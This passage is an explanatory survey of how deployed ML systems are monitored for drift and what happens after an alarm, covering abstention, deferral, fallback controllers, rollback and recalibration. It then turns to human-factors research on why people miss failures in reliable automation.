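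A fixed baseline has its own drawback, because harmless changes accumulate too. If a shop's customers gradually get older, its data will eventually differ from any fixed reference batch, even if its model still works. Running both kinds of comparison helps, but somebody still has to decide when to accept new conditions as normal.

### Harmless and harmful drift

The rise from 575 flags to 725 shows that something has changed, but not whether the classifier is making more errors. If the unfamiliar share has risen to 3%, the number of extra errors depends on the classifier's error rate on unfamiliar cases. If that rate is 4%, the same as on familiar cases, it makes no more errors than before. At 40% it makes 72 more a day, and at 100% it makes 192 more. Alternatively, a new camera might have produced almost the same flag count by raising the detector's flag rate on familiar cases from 5% to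 6.5%, while the classifier remained as accurate as before on those cases.

Concept drift can cause the opposite problem, increasing errors without increasing flags. Suppose a rule changes overnight and makes 5% of the classifier's correct answers wrong, while the inputs stay the same. The error rate more than doubles, to 9.1%, but the flag count and the model's outputs don't change. The people who check 200 answers, however, find about 18 errors instead of nine, which is more than three standard deviations above normal on the first day. So checking a small sample is worthwhile even when a good input monitor is already in place.

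Software can sometimes estimate the current error rate before the correct answers arrive, by adjusting old labelled data to resemble the new inputs. The accuracy of the estimate depends on why the inputs changed. Leest and colleagues tested this on the music service, using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of predicted leavers who left with the share of actual leavers the model identified. One method gives more weight to old customers who resemble the current ones. Its estimate was off by 0.01 when listening had really fallen. When a simulated fault had recorded zero listening for half the customers, it was off by 0.16, which was worse than the 0.09 error from assuming that performance hadn't changed. A method that assumes a recording fault was off by 0.05 for the fault and 0.41 for the real fall in listening.

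Leest and colleagues combined the two ideas by recreating known faults in the old data and then reweighting the customers. On a benchmark of 12 datasets with simulated missing values, their estimates of accuracy were off by an average of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 3.4 points when assuming no change. In their main experiments, the software was given the faults that had occurred, but identifying them would often be the hard part in practice.

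The demonstration on the music service also shows how poorly the size of a change predicts its effect. In week 6, a fault removed the profile data of a substantial share of customers, but repairing it would have improved predictions very little. In week 12, replacing out-of-date listening data with current data would have lowered the F1 score. The method also failed to detect a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of customers leaving nearly doubled.

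Another approach is to wait until the correct answers are known and act only on evidence of both drift and lost reliability. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, tested such a rule on 1.35 million loans. They trained a model on loans issued before 2010 to predict which borrowers would default, then evaluated it on each year from 2010 to 2018. Their drift score averages the changes in numerical features, measured by the KS statistic, and in categorical features, measured by a similar distance.

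If drift is low, the rule does nothing. If drift is moderate, it adjusts the model's stated probabilities, but only if they have become unreliable. If drift is severe, it retrains the model even when performance hasn't suffered. The rule therefore requires evidence of harm only for moderate drift, although the paper presents that requirement as a general safeguard against unnecessary updates.

| Policy | Mean AUC | Cost |
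|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.608 | 0 |
| Adjust probabilities every year | 0.608 | 9 |
| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 45 |
| Drift-triggered rule | 0.641 | 12 |

Each retraining adds 5 to the cost and each adjustment adds 1. Rahman and Tabassum describe the rule's updates as one retraining and two adjustments, which would total 7. The other 5 in the reported cost may be the initial training. On these figures, the rule kept more than half the benefit of yearly retraining at about a quarter of the cost.

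The evidence that drift is a good trigger for retraining is weaker. Rahman and Tabassum chose the drift thresholds using the same nine years on which they tested the rule, which gave the rule an advantage no real lender would have. They also claim that performance varied less from year to year than with yearly retraining, but the confidence intervals overlap almost entirely. They did not test a less frequent schedule, such as retraining every four years, which might have done as well. They also assume that the outcomes of one year's loans are known in time to update the model for the next, although a lender can hardly know by January whether someone who borrowed in December will default.

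### Monitors for high-risk groups

An overall error rate can hide serious harm to a small group. Suppose 2% of the invented classifier's cases, 200 a day, come from one hospital, and the error rate there doubles from 4.36% to 8.72%. Even if people check every answer, they will find only about nine more errors a day across all cases, a rise of 0.4 standard deviations. Among the hospital's 200 cases, the same nine errors are a rise of three standard deviations. Watching groups separately makes detection much faster if somebody has chosen the right groups. Each extra group is another test, so false alarms also increase.

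Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) applied this idea in *DriftGuard* to software that detects abusive comments. They trained a classifier on earlier comments from the Civil Comments collection and tested it on 6,500 comments from 2017. One monitor compared the overall text of the two sets by counting short sequences of characters, and gave a distance score of 0.08, far below its alarm threshold of 0.30. But the share of comments that attacked people's identity had risen by 3.3 percentage points, and the share that were abusive but missed by the classifier by 1.2 points. Both increases exceeded their alarm thresholds of 0.5 points. A monitor that tracked the comments' average score for identity attacks also raised an alarm.

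This supports watching dangerous groups of cases separately, but it doesn't show that software can do so without human judgement. All three measurements that raised alarms relied on labels in the dataset. The measurements that used only the classifier's outputs, such as its average uncertainty and the share of comments it classified as abusive, hardly changed. Xin and colleagues suggest that a live system could use delayed human reviews or other indirect signs of risk, but they did not test this.

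The result also depends on the proportion of comments that are abusive. The reported figures imply that about half of the 2017 comments were. If only 5% had been abusive in both periods, the same decline in the classifier's ability to spot them would have raised the missed share by about 0.1 percentage points, too little to trigger an alarm.

In a second test, Xin and colleagues trained the classifier on one collection of comments and tested it on another that people had written to be difficult. The share of all comments that were abusive and missed rose by 13 percentage points, and this time the classifier's uncertainty also rose sharply. The overall text monitor scored 0.28, again below the 0.30 threshold. A slightly lower threshold would have caught this shift, so the first test is the main evidence against overall monitoring.

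### When the measurements are wrong

All these methods depend on correct measurements. Suppose the software that records the checkers' verdicts develops a fault and stores 20% of the errors they find as correct answers. After the invented classifier's drift, the true error rate is 5.08%, but the recorded rate is 4.06%. Because this is below the normal 4.36%, the classifier appears to have improved, and CUSUM will probably not raise an alarm. Engineers can test for such faults by planting answers they know to be wrong among those being checked. If they planted 20, software with this fault would have only about a 1% chance of recording them all as errors.

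Bajaj calls it "evaluation blindness" when a system is failing but every measurement in use looks normal. The blindness is incidental if a suitable monitor exists but nobody has installed it, and structural if no available signal could reveal the failure. By these definitions, a team that watches only the average of 300 features may have incidental blindness, while concept drift that changes neither inputs nor outputs causes structural blindness until correct answers arrive. Bajaj also cites a study in which the diversity of a system's outputs fell by a factor of 6.5 over five evaluations, which a monitor of accuracy would have missed because accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88.

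The definition is more useful than the statistics that accompany it. Bajaj collected 50 incidents, of which 36 came from public records and 14 were composites of common patterns. Of the 36, Bajaj classified 19, or 53%, as silent, meaning that no alarm went off and people discovered the failure through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. One person assigned these labels. A second person's labels matched on 20 incidents, but that check covered only the type of failure, not whether it was silent. One of the incidents is the British Post Office's Horizon scandal, which involved conventional accounting software, not AI.

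Some of the supporting detail is also unreliable. Bajaj describes a bug in a widely used library for training language models, in which the code averaged over a whole sequence instead of using a separate value for each token. But the title given for the correction describes the opposite change, from separate values to the average. Several references also have dates that conflict with their catalogue numbers.

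The 53% is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often AI failures go unnoticed. It also includes five failures of evaluation, a category that Bajaj defines as silent. Without those five, the figure is 14 of 31, or 45%. Both figures are based only on failures that eventually became public, many of them through courts and regulators, and exclude any that remain undiscovered.

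## What a deployed system does after an alarm

An alarm prevents harm only if a person or another part of the system can act on it in time. Hodge and colleagues describe an update strategy that developers write before deployment. It sets out the immediate response to each alert, how to assess its impact and how to fix the cause. If the alarm concerns a single case, the system can withhold its answer, switch to a simpler mode, ask a person or stop. An alarm about drift usually leaves time to retrain the model, adjust its probabilities or restore an earlier version.

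### Abstention

A model abstains when it declines to answer a case and passes it to a person or a simpler system. To do this it needs a risk score r(x) for each case x, such as one minus its confidence, and a threshold τ. It answers only if r(x) ≤ τ. Two quantities describe the result, which *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) defines for models that choose among options. Coverage is the share of cases the model answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases:

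R(τ) = Pr(answer is wrong | r(x) ≤ τ).

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every threshold. Suppose the 10% of the invented classifier's cases with the highest risk scores contain 60% of its 436 daily errors, and the next 10% contain another 20%.

| Cases answered | Coverage | Errors among them | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100% | 436 | 4.36% |
| 9,000 | 90% | 174 | 1.9% |
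| 8,000 | 80% | 87 | 1.1% |

If the scores had no relation to errors, the risk would stay at 4.36% at any coverage. Perfect scores would bring it to zero at 95.64% coverage. The hypothetical detector of unfamiliar inputs flags 575 cases and stops 52 errors. Abstaining on the cases it flags would hardly help, since the risk would still be 4.07% at 94.25% coverage.

Developers need labelled cases to choose τ, and must allow for chance. If a model makes 10 errors on 1,000 answered test cases, they can be 95% confident only that the true risk is below about 1.7%. Conformal risk control keeps the average loss below a chosen level, for many kinds of loss. It assumes exchangeability (*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, 2026), which means that shuffling the test cases with later ones would not change their joint probability, but drift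 violates this assumption.

*Certify or Refuse* (2026) makes a weaker assumption, that each kind of input becomes at most B times as common in use as in the labelled data, while the relationship between inputs and labels, P(Y given X), stays the same. With B at 5, a guarantee could in principle still hold if the share of unfamiliar inputs rose from 1% to 5%. It can't cover a kind of input absent from the labelled data, because no finite B is large enough.

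According to *Learning When to Stop* (2026), a model that can abstain can have theoretical guarantees even under arbitrary shifts in its inputs, where guarantees are impossible for models that must always answer. However, a model that can abstain may answer nothing if every new input is unlike its training data.

Practical methods are less cautious. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) tested models that can decline to answer. For each share of cases answered, it compared the models' accuracy with the accuracy they would reach if they chose perfectly which cases to answer. The gap widened as the inputs shifted further from the training data, because the models kept answering cases they got wrong. The tests included cancer-detection images from a hospital that had not supplied training data.

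### Deferral to a person

Abstention makes sense only if whoever receives the case is likely to do better. In learning to defer, the model compares its own expected error with a person's. For numerical predictions, *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) gives the cost of using the model's prediction h(x) as (Y − h(x))², and the cost of using the expert's answer M as (Y − M)² + β. Y is the true value and β is a fee for consulting the expert. For a classifier, the corresponding rule is to defer when

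model's chance of error > person's chance of error + β,

with β measured as a fraction of the cost of an error. If the person is wrong 5% of the time and β is 0.02, the model should defer a case on which its own chance of error is 10% and keep one on which it is 4%.

Both estimates come from familiar data, so both can be wrong after a shift. On an unfamiliar case, the model might still put its chance of error at 4% when the true figure is 40%, and so keep a case it should have deferred. The estimate for the person can be just as wrong. A doctor who misreads 5% of ordinary scans may misread far more from an unfamiliar machine, and training data made up only of ordinary scans would not show this. The model also receives the doctor's answers only on cases it defers, so there may never be data on how well the doctor would have done on the others.

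Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, tested deferral in models that detect glaucoma, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. They compared two methods that learn when to defer with five that defer whenever an uncertainty score is too high. Good deferral should raise accuracy on the images the model keeps. When they added noise to the images, one of the learned methods became less accurate on the images it kept as it deferred more, so it was mostly deferring images it would have classified correctly. Even on ordinary images, it had learned to defer those that showed glaucoma, whether or not it could recognise the disease.

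Some of the uncertainty methods coped better. The best was SWAG, which samples several sets of weights for the network and measures how much the resulting predictions vary. But another lost accuracy as it deferred more, even on ordinary images. On photographs from a camera that was not in the training data, no model classified well enough for a meaningful test of deferral. The experiment covered only one disease and two learned methods, so it is weak evidence against learned deferral in general.

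A person's reliability also changes over time, for example through fatigue. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) point out in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* that most earlier deferral methods treat it as fixed. Their method uses the expert's recent record of right and wrong answers to adjust when it defers, and it adapted better than earlier methods in tests on image classification, medical diagnosis and hate speech. It can only be as up to date as that record, which is a problem where correct answers take months to arrive.

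### Fallback controllers

A machine that is already moving can't just withhold its output after an alarm, so engineers often give it a fallback, in an arrangement called runtime assurance. A complex controller normally runs the machine, and a monitor can switch control to a simple one. Engineers may be unable to prove much about the complex controller, particularly if it contains a neural network, but they can prove that the simple one will keep the machine safe if it takes over within a defined set of conditions. The monitor has to switch before the machine leaves that set. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues note that aviation and partly automated vehicles often use monitors of this general kind.

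Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, about 45 miles per hour, and its fallback is to brake at 5 metres per second squared after a delay of half a second. With speed v, delay t and deceleration a, it needs

vt + v²/2a = 10 + 40 = 50 metres

to stop. The monitor must apply the brakes while at least 50 metres of clear road remain, even if the main controller's plan looks sensible. An advantage of this design is that the monitor needs to know only the car's speed and the clear distance, and doesn't have to judge whether the neural network is right. However, if the distance comes from the same cameras and network as the plan, one error can mislead both.

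The fallback also works only within a limited range of conditions. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 2.5 metres per second squared, it needs 90 metres to stop, and a proof that assumed a dry road no longer applies.

False alarms also matter more when each one changes how the machine moves. A monitor that checks once a second with a 0.1% false alarm rate would cause 3.6 unnecessary takeovers an hour. Waiting for three alarms in a row would prevent many of them, but the car would travel another 40 metres between the first alarm and the third.

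A car's fallback can end with the car stopped, but an aircraft's fallback must keep it flying until it lands, using whatever sensors and control surfaces still work. Holding altitude and heading gains time, but a pilot or another automatic system still has to land the aircraft. Turning the automation off may not be an option. The X-29, for example, was unstable, so any fallback had to include another automatic controller.

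### Stopping or handing over

Stopping is not always safe on the road either. During the 2025 power cut in San Francisco, a driverless Waymo taxi blocked a fire engine on its way to a fire, according to a message from the mayor quoted in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). In November 2026, several Waymo taxis caused traffic jams because they could not get through flooded streets, and the company paused its service in the city, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*. To stop safely, a vehicle must be able to reach a place where it can wait without causing harm. This is easier if the company withdraws its vehicles before a storm than if it waits for them to get stuck.

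Drivers need time to take back control from an automated system. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton reported in 2017 that 26 drivers in a simulator, travelling at 70 miles per hour with no emergency, took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when asked. They took longer when they had been doing another task. At that speed, a car covers about 60 metres in 1.9 seconds and 800 metres in 25.7 seconds.

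In 2019, Bo Zhang and colleagues combined the results of 129 studies and found that drivers took over from automated systems faster, on average, in urgent situations, and more slowly when they were using a handheld device. But takeover time measures only how soon a driver resumes control. The driver may need longer to understand the situation, and may be out of practice after months of automated driving.

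The automated system has to keep driving safely while the driver takes over. If its sensors detect a problem 150 metres ahead, at 70 miles per hour it can give less than five seconds' warning. That is enough for some drivers but not all, so the car also needs a fallback in case the driver doesn't respond.

### Many requests at once

Driverless taxis have no driver to take over, so they ask remote operators for help. One operator can serve many vehicles as long as they need help at different times. Suppose 1,000 vehicles each need one minute of help in every 100 minutes. On average, this occupies

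1,000 × 1/100 = 10 operators.

If vehicles request help independently of one another, more than 20 will need it at the same moment less than 0.2% of the time, so a team of 20 would be ample.

Unfamiliar events break this independence, because a storm or a power cut affects vehicles across a city at once. If each vehicle now needs one minute of help in every five, the fleet needs 200 operators on average. A team of 20 can help only 20 vehicles a minute, so each vehicle gets help once every 50 minutes. It spends four of those minutes driving, one with an operator and 45 stopped in the queue, so about 900 of the 1,000 vehicles are waiting at any moment. If requests arrive at random, about two-thirds of the fleet stops within the first five minutes. Waymo said a spike in requests delayed its responses during the San Francisco power cut, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage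 raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

Keeping 200 operators on duty for a rare event would be expensive. Withdrawing half the fleet would cut the number needed to 100, which is still five times the size of the team. Training the vehicles to handle more situations without contacting an operator would reduce the load, but it would also remove a human check when conditions are least familiar.

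Deferring to human reviewers has the same weakness. At a minute each, the hypothetical classifier's 575 daily flags take about 10 hours to review, which two people can manage. If a new camera made half of all cases unfamiliar, the same detector would flag 4,250 cases a day, enough work for nine people.

### Rollback

Rolling back means restoring an earlier version of a model or an earlier state of a system. Restoring last month's model can undo a faulty update. It doesn't help if the update was sound and the world has changed, because last month's model was trained on even older data. An organisation that uses another company's model may have no earlier version to restore.

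For an AI agent, rollback usually means returning its memory and plans to a point before the mistake. Wang and colleagues estimated that this would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs they examined. In 56 runs the fault was in the plan, the task description or a rule about when to stop, so the agents would have repeated it. In the other four, the fault had spread to shared information that restoring one agent would not correct. A language model made these judgements, and nobody reran the agents to test them.

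Even a rollback that works correctly has to return to a state saved before the original mistake. The visible failure usually came long after that mistake, so restoring the most recent saved state would often restore the mistake as well. The agents or their software tried to recover in 34 runs, usually by trying again or changing the plan, but no attempt fully removed the faulty information.

Changes an agent makes to outside systems are harder to undo. Rolling back the agent that renamed its chat account would not have restored the account's old name. A restored agent may also repeat a completed action, such as a payment. Conventional software prevents this by attaching a key to each request so that the receiver can ignore duplicates. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent's language model rewrites the request and may word it differently, so a key derived from the original request may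 not match.

### Recalibration and retraining

Recalibration adjusts a model's stated probabilities without changing the model. It works well for label shift. In the earlier diagnostic example, the developers need to know only the new disease rate. When the rate rises from 2% to 20%, the odds of disease before seeing symptoms rise from 2/98 to 20/80, a factor of 12.25. Multiplying the model's old odds for the symptom pattern, 0.163, by 12.25 gives new odds of 2, which correspond to the correct probability of 67%.

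This adjustment leaves the ranking of patients unchanged, so it can't correct a poor ranking. In the loan experiment by Rahman and Tabassum, yearly recalibration reduced the average calibration error from 0.035 to 0.026 but did not improve the AUC. Performance also varied more from year to year than without updates, but this may be chance because there were only nine years of data.

Retraining can improve the ranking, but it needs correct answers from the new conditions. If people check 200 random cases a day and 1% are unfamiliar, they will take 500 days to collect 1,000 unfamiliar examples. If they instead check 200 flagged cases a day and 14% are unfamiliar, they will take about 36 days. The developers then have to test whether the new model does worse on the old cases. *SHIFT-JEV* aims to accept a new version only if it improves accuracy in the new conditions without reducing it in earlier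 ones.

Retraining on corrupted data can turn a temporary fault into a lasting one. Suppose the data pipeline of the music service described earlier records zero listening for half its customers, and the company retrains its model on those records. The model will learn that zero listening is a weak predictor of who will leave. Once engineers repair the pipeline, the model will underestimate the risk of losing customers who really have stopped listening.

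A model can also influence its own future training data. A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, and Rahman and Tabassum's data contain only loans that were granted. Suppose a model estimates one group's risk of default at 30% when it is really 10%, and the lender refuses anyone whose estimated risk is above 20%. The lender will never collect the repayment records that would correct the mistake, however often it retrains the model. Lending to a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse would reveal the error, but would also cause some extra defaults.

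The effect is more direct if developers use a model's answers as training labels. The invented classifier would mislabel 4% of familiar cases and 40% of unfamiliar ones, where it most needs to improve. If the developers also tested the old model against its own answers, it would score 100%.

### Planned updates to medical devices

Regulation can limit how quickly a manufacturer responds to drift. *AEGIS*, a proposal for overseeing medical AI after its release, notes that manufacturers generally lock such devices once regulators have authorised them, and that later changes need controlled validation and regulatory assessment. It adds that the adverse event database of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can't capture gradual declines in performance, because they are not reportable events.

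The FDA lets manufacturers seek permission for some updates in advance, through a predetermined change control plan that it reviews along with the device. Its current final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact. The guidance is not binding, but the plans have a basis in law. According to the previous version of the guidance (2024), section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act exempts changes consistent with an approved plan from the usual further application.

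The makers of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a form of lung scarring, used such a plan to retrain it. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original. No patient could appear in both the training and test data, and the developers had to confirm that the new version was not inferior to the old one in specific patient groups.

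Researchers found predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) for only 43 of 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4% (Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). They said this may be a missed opportunity and that the barriers to wider use are still unknown.

A plan also does little to help with a failure that nobody foresaw. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that such a plan does not give blanket permission for autonomous learning, new uses or unrestricted replacement of the model. For example, a manufacturer could plan to retrain on images from new scanners, but might need a new application if responding to an alarm required a different kind of model. The European Union's AI Act makes a similar exception for changes that the provider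 defined in its initial assessment, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed those definitions must be.

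## Why people miss failures in automation that usually works

Designers often expect a person to notice when an automated system has reached its limits and to take over. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper mainly about industrial plants, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation itself makes people worse at this. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which usually means watching the automatic controls and stepping in when they fail. Operators who run a plant by hand know its current state and practise controlling it every day. If they only watch, they lose that practice, and then have to take over when something has gone wrong and the work needs more skill than usual.

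Automatic systems are also hard to monitor. A company may install a computer because it makes better and faster decisions than a person, so the operator can't check each decision in real time. Automatic controls can also hide a fault. If a tank starts to leak, for example, a valve may open wider to keep the level steady, and the level gauge will read normal until the valve can open no further. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, and considered a gradual decline in performance a drawback.

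Her paper is an argument and reports no experiment of its own. Psychologists have tested several of the effects it describes, and these have different causes and need different remedies.

### Long watches

In 1948, 35 years before Bainbridge's paper, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth published the classic experiment on watching for rare events. He wanted to know why military radar operators missed targets late in a watch. He had people watch a pointer on a blank clock face for two hours. The pointer moved one step every second, but 12 times in each half-hour it jumped two steps, and the watcher had to press a key. In the main test, 25 men missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour, 26% in the second, 27% in the third and 28% in the fourth. Psychologists call this fall in detection the vigilance decrement.

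Bainbridge cited Mackworth's work to claim that even a highly motivated person can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens, and concluded that monitoring for unlikely faults is humanly impossible. Mackworth's figures are less extreme, since his watchers still caught 72% of the double steps they were watching for at the end of two hours, and almost all the decline came between the first half-hour and the second. But a double step came every two and a half minutes on average, and many automated systems fail far less often.

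The double step also lasted only an instant. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that vigilance experiments use such brief signals, while a radiologist's image stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. Mackworth's results therefore apply more directly to people watching a live display than to people reviewing a queue of cases.

### Automation complacency

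Unlike Mackworth's watchers, most operators have other work to do while they monitor. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, asked people to fly a simple flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. Participants kept a moving target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, while software monitored the gauges for faults. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, describe in more detail an experiment of this design with 24 participants.

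Sixteen faults occurred in each 10-minute block. For one group, the software caught the same number in every block, 14 for half the participants and 9 for the other half. For a second group, the number alternated between 14 and 9 from block to block. The researchers told all participants that the software was imperfect and that they had to catch whatever it missed. When the software missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the fault disappeared after 10 seconds if the participant didn't respond.

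The two groups differed significantly in every block except the first. People with variable automation soon caught more than 80% of the faults the automation missed, while those with constant automation continued to catch few. A 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey gives the original study's averages as 82% for the variable group and 33% for the constant group. In the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the automation off. The constant group then caught more faults, but never as many as the variable group. Parasuraman and colleagues also found that people detected failures very efficiently with either kind of automation when monitoring the gauges was their only task.

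Checking a system less because it has been reliable is called automation complacency. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that a low detection rate does not prove the operator is at fault, although the term suggests it. A person with three tasks has to divide their attention, and even someone who divides it in the best possible way will miss some faults. In this experiment, a person who glanced at the gauges every 30 seconds would see only a third of the 10-second faults, about the same share as the constant group caught.

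Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference in detection between the half of the constant group whose software missed seven faults in ten minutes and the half whose software missed two. This counts against the idea that participants were dividing their attention sensibly, because they should have checked the less reliable software more often. But each half had so few people that the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

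### Rare targets in visual search

People also miss rare targets in a task that lasts only seconds and has their full attention. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), observers looked for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs, a rough imitation of an airport baggage X-ray. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect.

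Two years later, Fleck and Mitroff repeated the experiment in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. The only change was that half of their 20 observers could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Displays with a target | Missed, no correction key | Missed, correction key |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Without their corrections, the observers with the key would have missed 27% of the rarest targets. In most of those cases they had seen the tool but had already pressed "absent", as they had done dozens of times in a row. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that rarity mainly causes mistakes of action, not perception. That conclusion seems too broad. In 2009 Michael Van Wert, Todd Horowitz and Jeremy Wolfe reported that observers who could correct their answers still frequently missed some kinds of rare target. In *Reducing the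 low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues tracked observers' eyes as they searched for two letters, each present in 10% of displays. The observers missed 32% of the targets, and in more than half of those cases they had never looked at the target.

The effect also occurs outside the laboratory. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study in which researchers added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal breast screening over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%, according to the original paper by Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe (2013). These six knew they were in a study, which may explain some of the difference. An earlier laboratory study of radiologists, cited by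 Fleck and Mitroff, found no significant effect of prevalence on accuracy.

People may miss a type of target because it is rare, even if targets as a whole are fairly common. In a mobile phone game that imitates baggage screening, players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that they found 92% of the kinds that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A person who monitors an automated system could likewise become good at spotting its usual errors and still miss an unusual one.

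### Misses that maximise accuracy

An observer who aims to be right as often as possible should miss some of these failures. Signal detection theory shows why by treating how well a person can tell failures from normal cases separately from how willing they are to report a failure.

Suppose each case gives the observer an impression x of how wrong it looks. For normal cases, x follows a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. For failures, it follows the same curve centred on d′, which measures the observer's sensitivity. The observer reports a failure whenever x is above a criterion c. If Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, then

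detection rate = 1 − Φ(c − d′)

false alarm rate = 1 − Φ(c).

To be right as often as possible, the observer should report a failure only when x makes failure more likely than not. At any x, the failure curve is exp(d′x − d′²/2) times as high as the normal curve. If p is the prevalence of failures, failure is the more likely explanation when p × exp(d′x − d′²/2) is greater than 1 − p. The best criterion is therefore

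c = d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/p) / d′.

An observer with a sensitivity (d′) of 2 detects 84% of failures at 50% prevalence, where the threshold for reporting a failure (c) is 1. At 1% prevalence, c rises to 3.3 and the observer detects only about 10%, even though d′ is still 2.

In 10,000 cases with 100 failures, the stricter criterion leads to 90 misses and 5 false alarms, for a total of 95 mistakes. Keeping the criterion at 1 would cut the misses to 16 but cause 1,571 false alarms. An observer who never reported anything would make 100 mistakes, so when failures are this rare, careful watching improves accuracy only from 99% to 99.05%.

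An employer usually cares more about misses. If a miss does k times as much harm as a false alarm, the criterion that minimises total harm is

c = d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/(kp)) / d′.

| Harm of a miss relative to a false alarm | Criterion | Failures detected, out of 100 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 10 | 5 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 44 | 158 |
| 99 | 1.0 | 84 | 1,571 |

An observer who weights misses 99 times as heavily as false alarms again detects 84% of failures, but 95% of the observer's reports are then false. Between the last two rows, each extra failure detected comes with about 35 more false alarms. Only greater sensitivity, perhaps from a clearer display or better training, can reduce both misses and false alarms.

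Real observers seem to shift their criterion in roughly this way. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that hits and false alarms generally both fall when targets become rarer. Fleck and Mitroff's published averages fit the theory closely. For observers without the correction key, the false alarm rate fell from 0.70% at 50% prevalence to 0.22% and then 0.06% as targets became rarer. Together with the miss rates, these figures give a d′ of about 3.7 at all three prevalences. The match is partly luck, because each false alarm rate is based on only a handful of false alarms.

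With a d′ of 3.7, an observer maximising accuracy would miss about 3% of targets at 50% prevalence and about 20% at 2% prevalence. The real observers missed 10% and 31%, so they were more reluctant to report a target than maximising accuracy would justify. The researchers had told them to treat the task like airport security, where a miss is much worse than a false alarm, and by that standard they missed far too many targets.

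The theory also assumes that the observer has examined the case, but a searcher can give up before reaching the target. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, attributes the usual pattern to both a stricter criterion and earlier quitting.

### Frequent alarms

Bainbridge thought that rare faults called for automatic alarms, but warned that a mass of flashing red lights would confuse the operator. In a 2014 study, Barbara Drew and colleagues recorded more than 2.5 million alarms from the monitors in 77 intensive care beds over 31 days, including 187 audible alarms per bed per day. Of the 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms that the researchers checked, 89% were false.

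People respond less often to alarms that are usually false. In 1995 James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton gave students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About nine in ten students roughly matched their response rate to the share of true alarms. This is a poor strategy whether or not missing a true alarm is worse than answering a false one. If the two errors were equally harmful, the students should have ignored every alarm when 25% were true and answered every alarm when 75% were. If misses were much worse, they should have answered every alarm in both cases.

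In the hypothetical example, the detector flags 575 cases a day, and the classifier is wrong on 52 of them, or 9%. Reviewers who matched their effort to that rate would check about 52 flags carefully. If they chose those flags at random, they would find about five of the 52 errors.

Habituation is a weakening response to anything that repeats. It differs from distrust of false alarms because it can happen even if every alarm is true. In 2015, Bonnie Anderson and colleagues reported brain scans of people looking at computer security warnings. Activity in visual areas dropped sharply by the second time a person saw the same warning, but dropped less when the warning's appearance kept changing. Fewer false alarms would reduce distrust, but habituation could still affect anyone who sees the same prompt all day, such as a programmer approving a coding agent's commands.

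### Situation awareness

A person who notices a failure must also understand what is going on. Mica Endsley calls this situation awareness, which means perceiving the relevant facts, understanding them and anticipating what will happen next. In 1995 Endsley and Esin Kiris published an experiment in which people made navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts. Some participants decided for themselves, some received recommendations, and some only watched the program decide. The program then failed, and everyone had to decide alone.

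In an experiment by Endsley and Kiris, people who had been using full automation took longer to decide after it failed, and had lower situation awareness, than people working manually. They had noticed about as many facts but understood them less well. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the change from actively working on a problem to passively watching the system solve it. If so, a better display would not fully restore awareness, because these participants had already seen the facts. Keeping people involved in the decisions should help more, and participants who had more control did lose less awareness.

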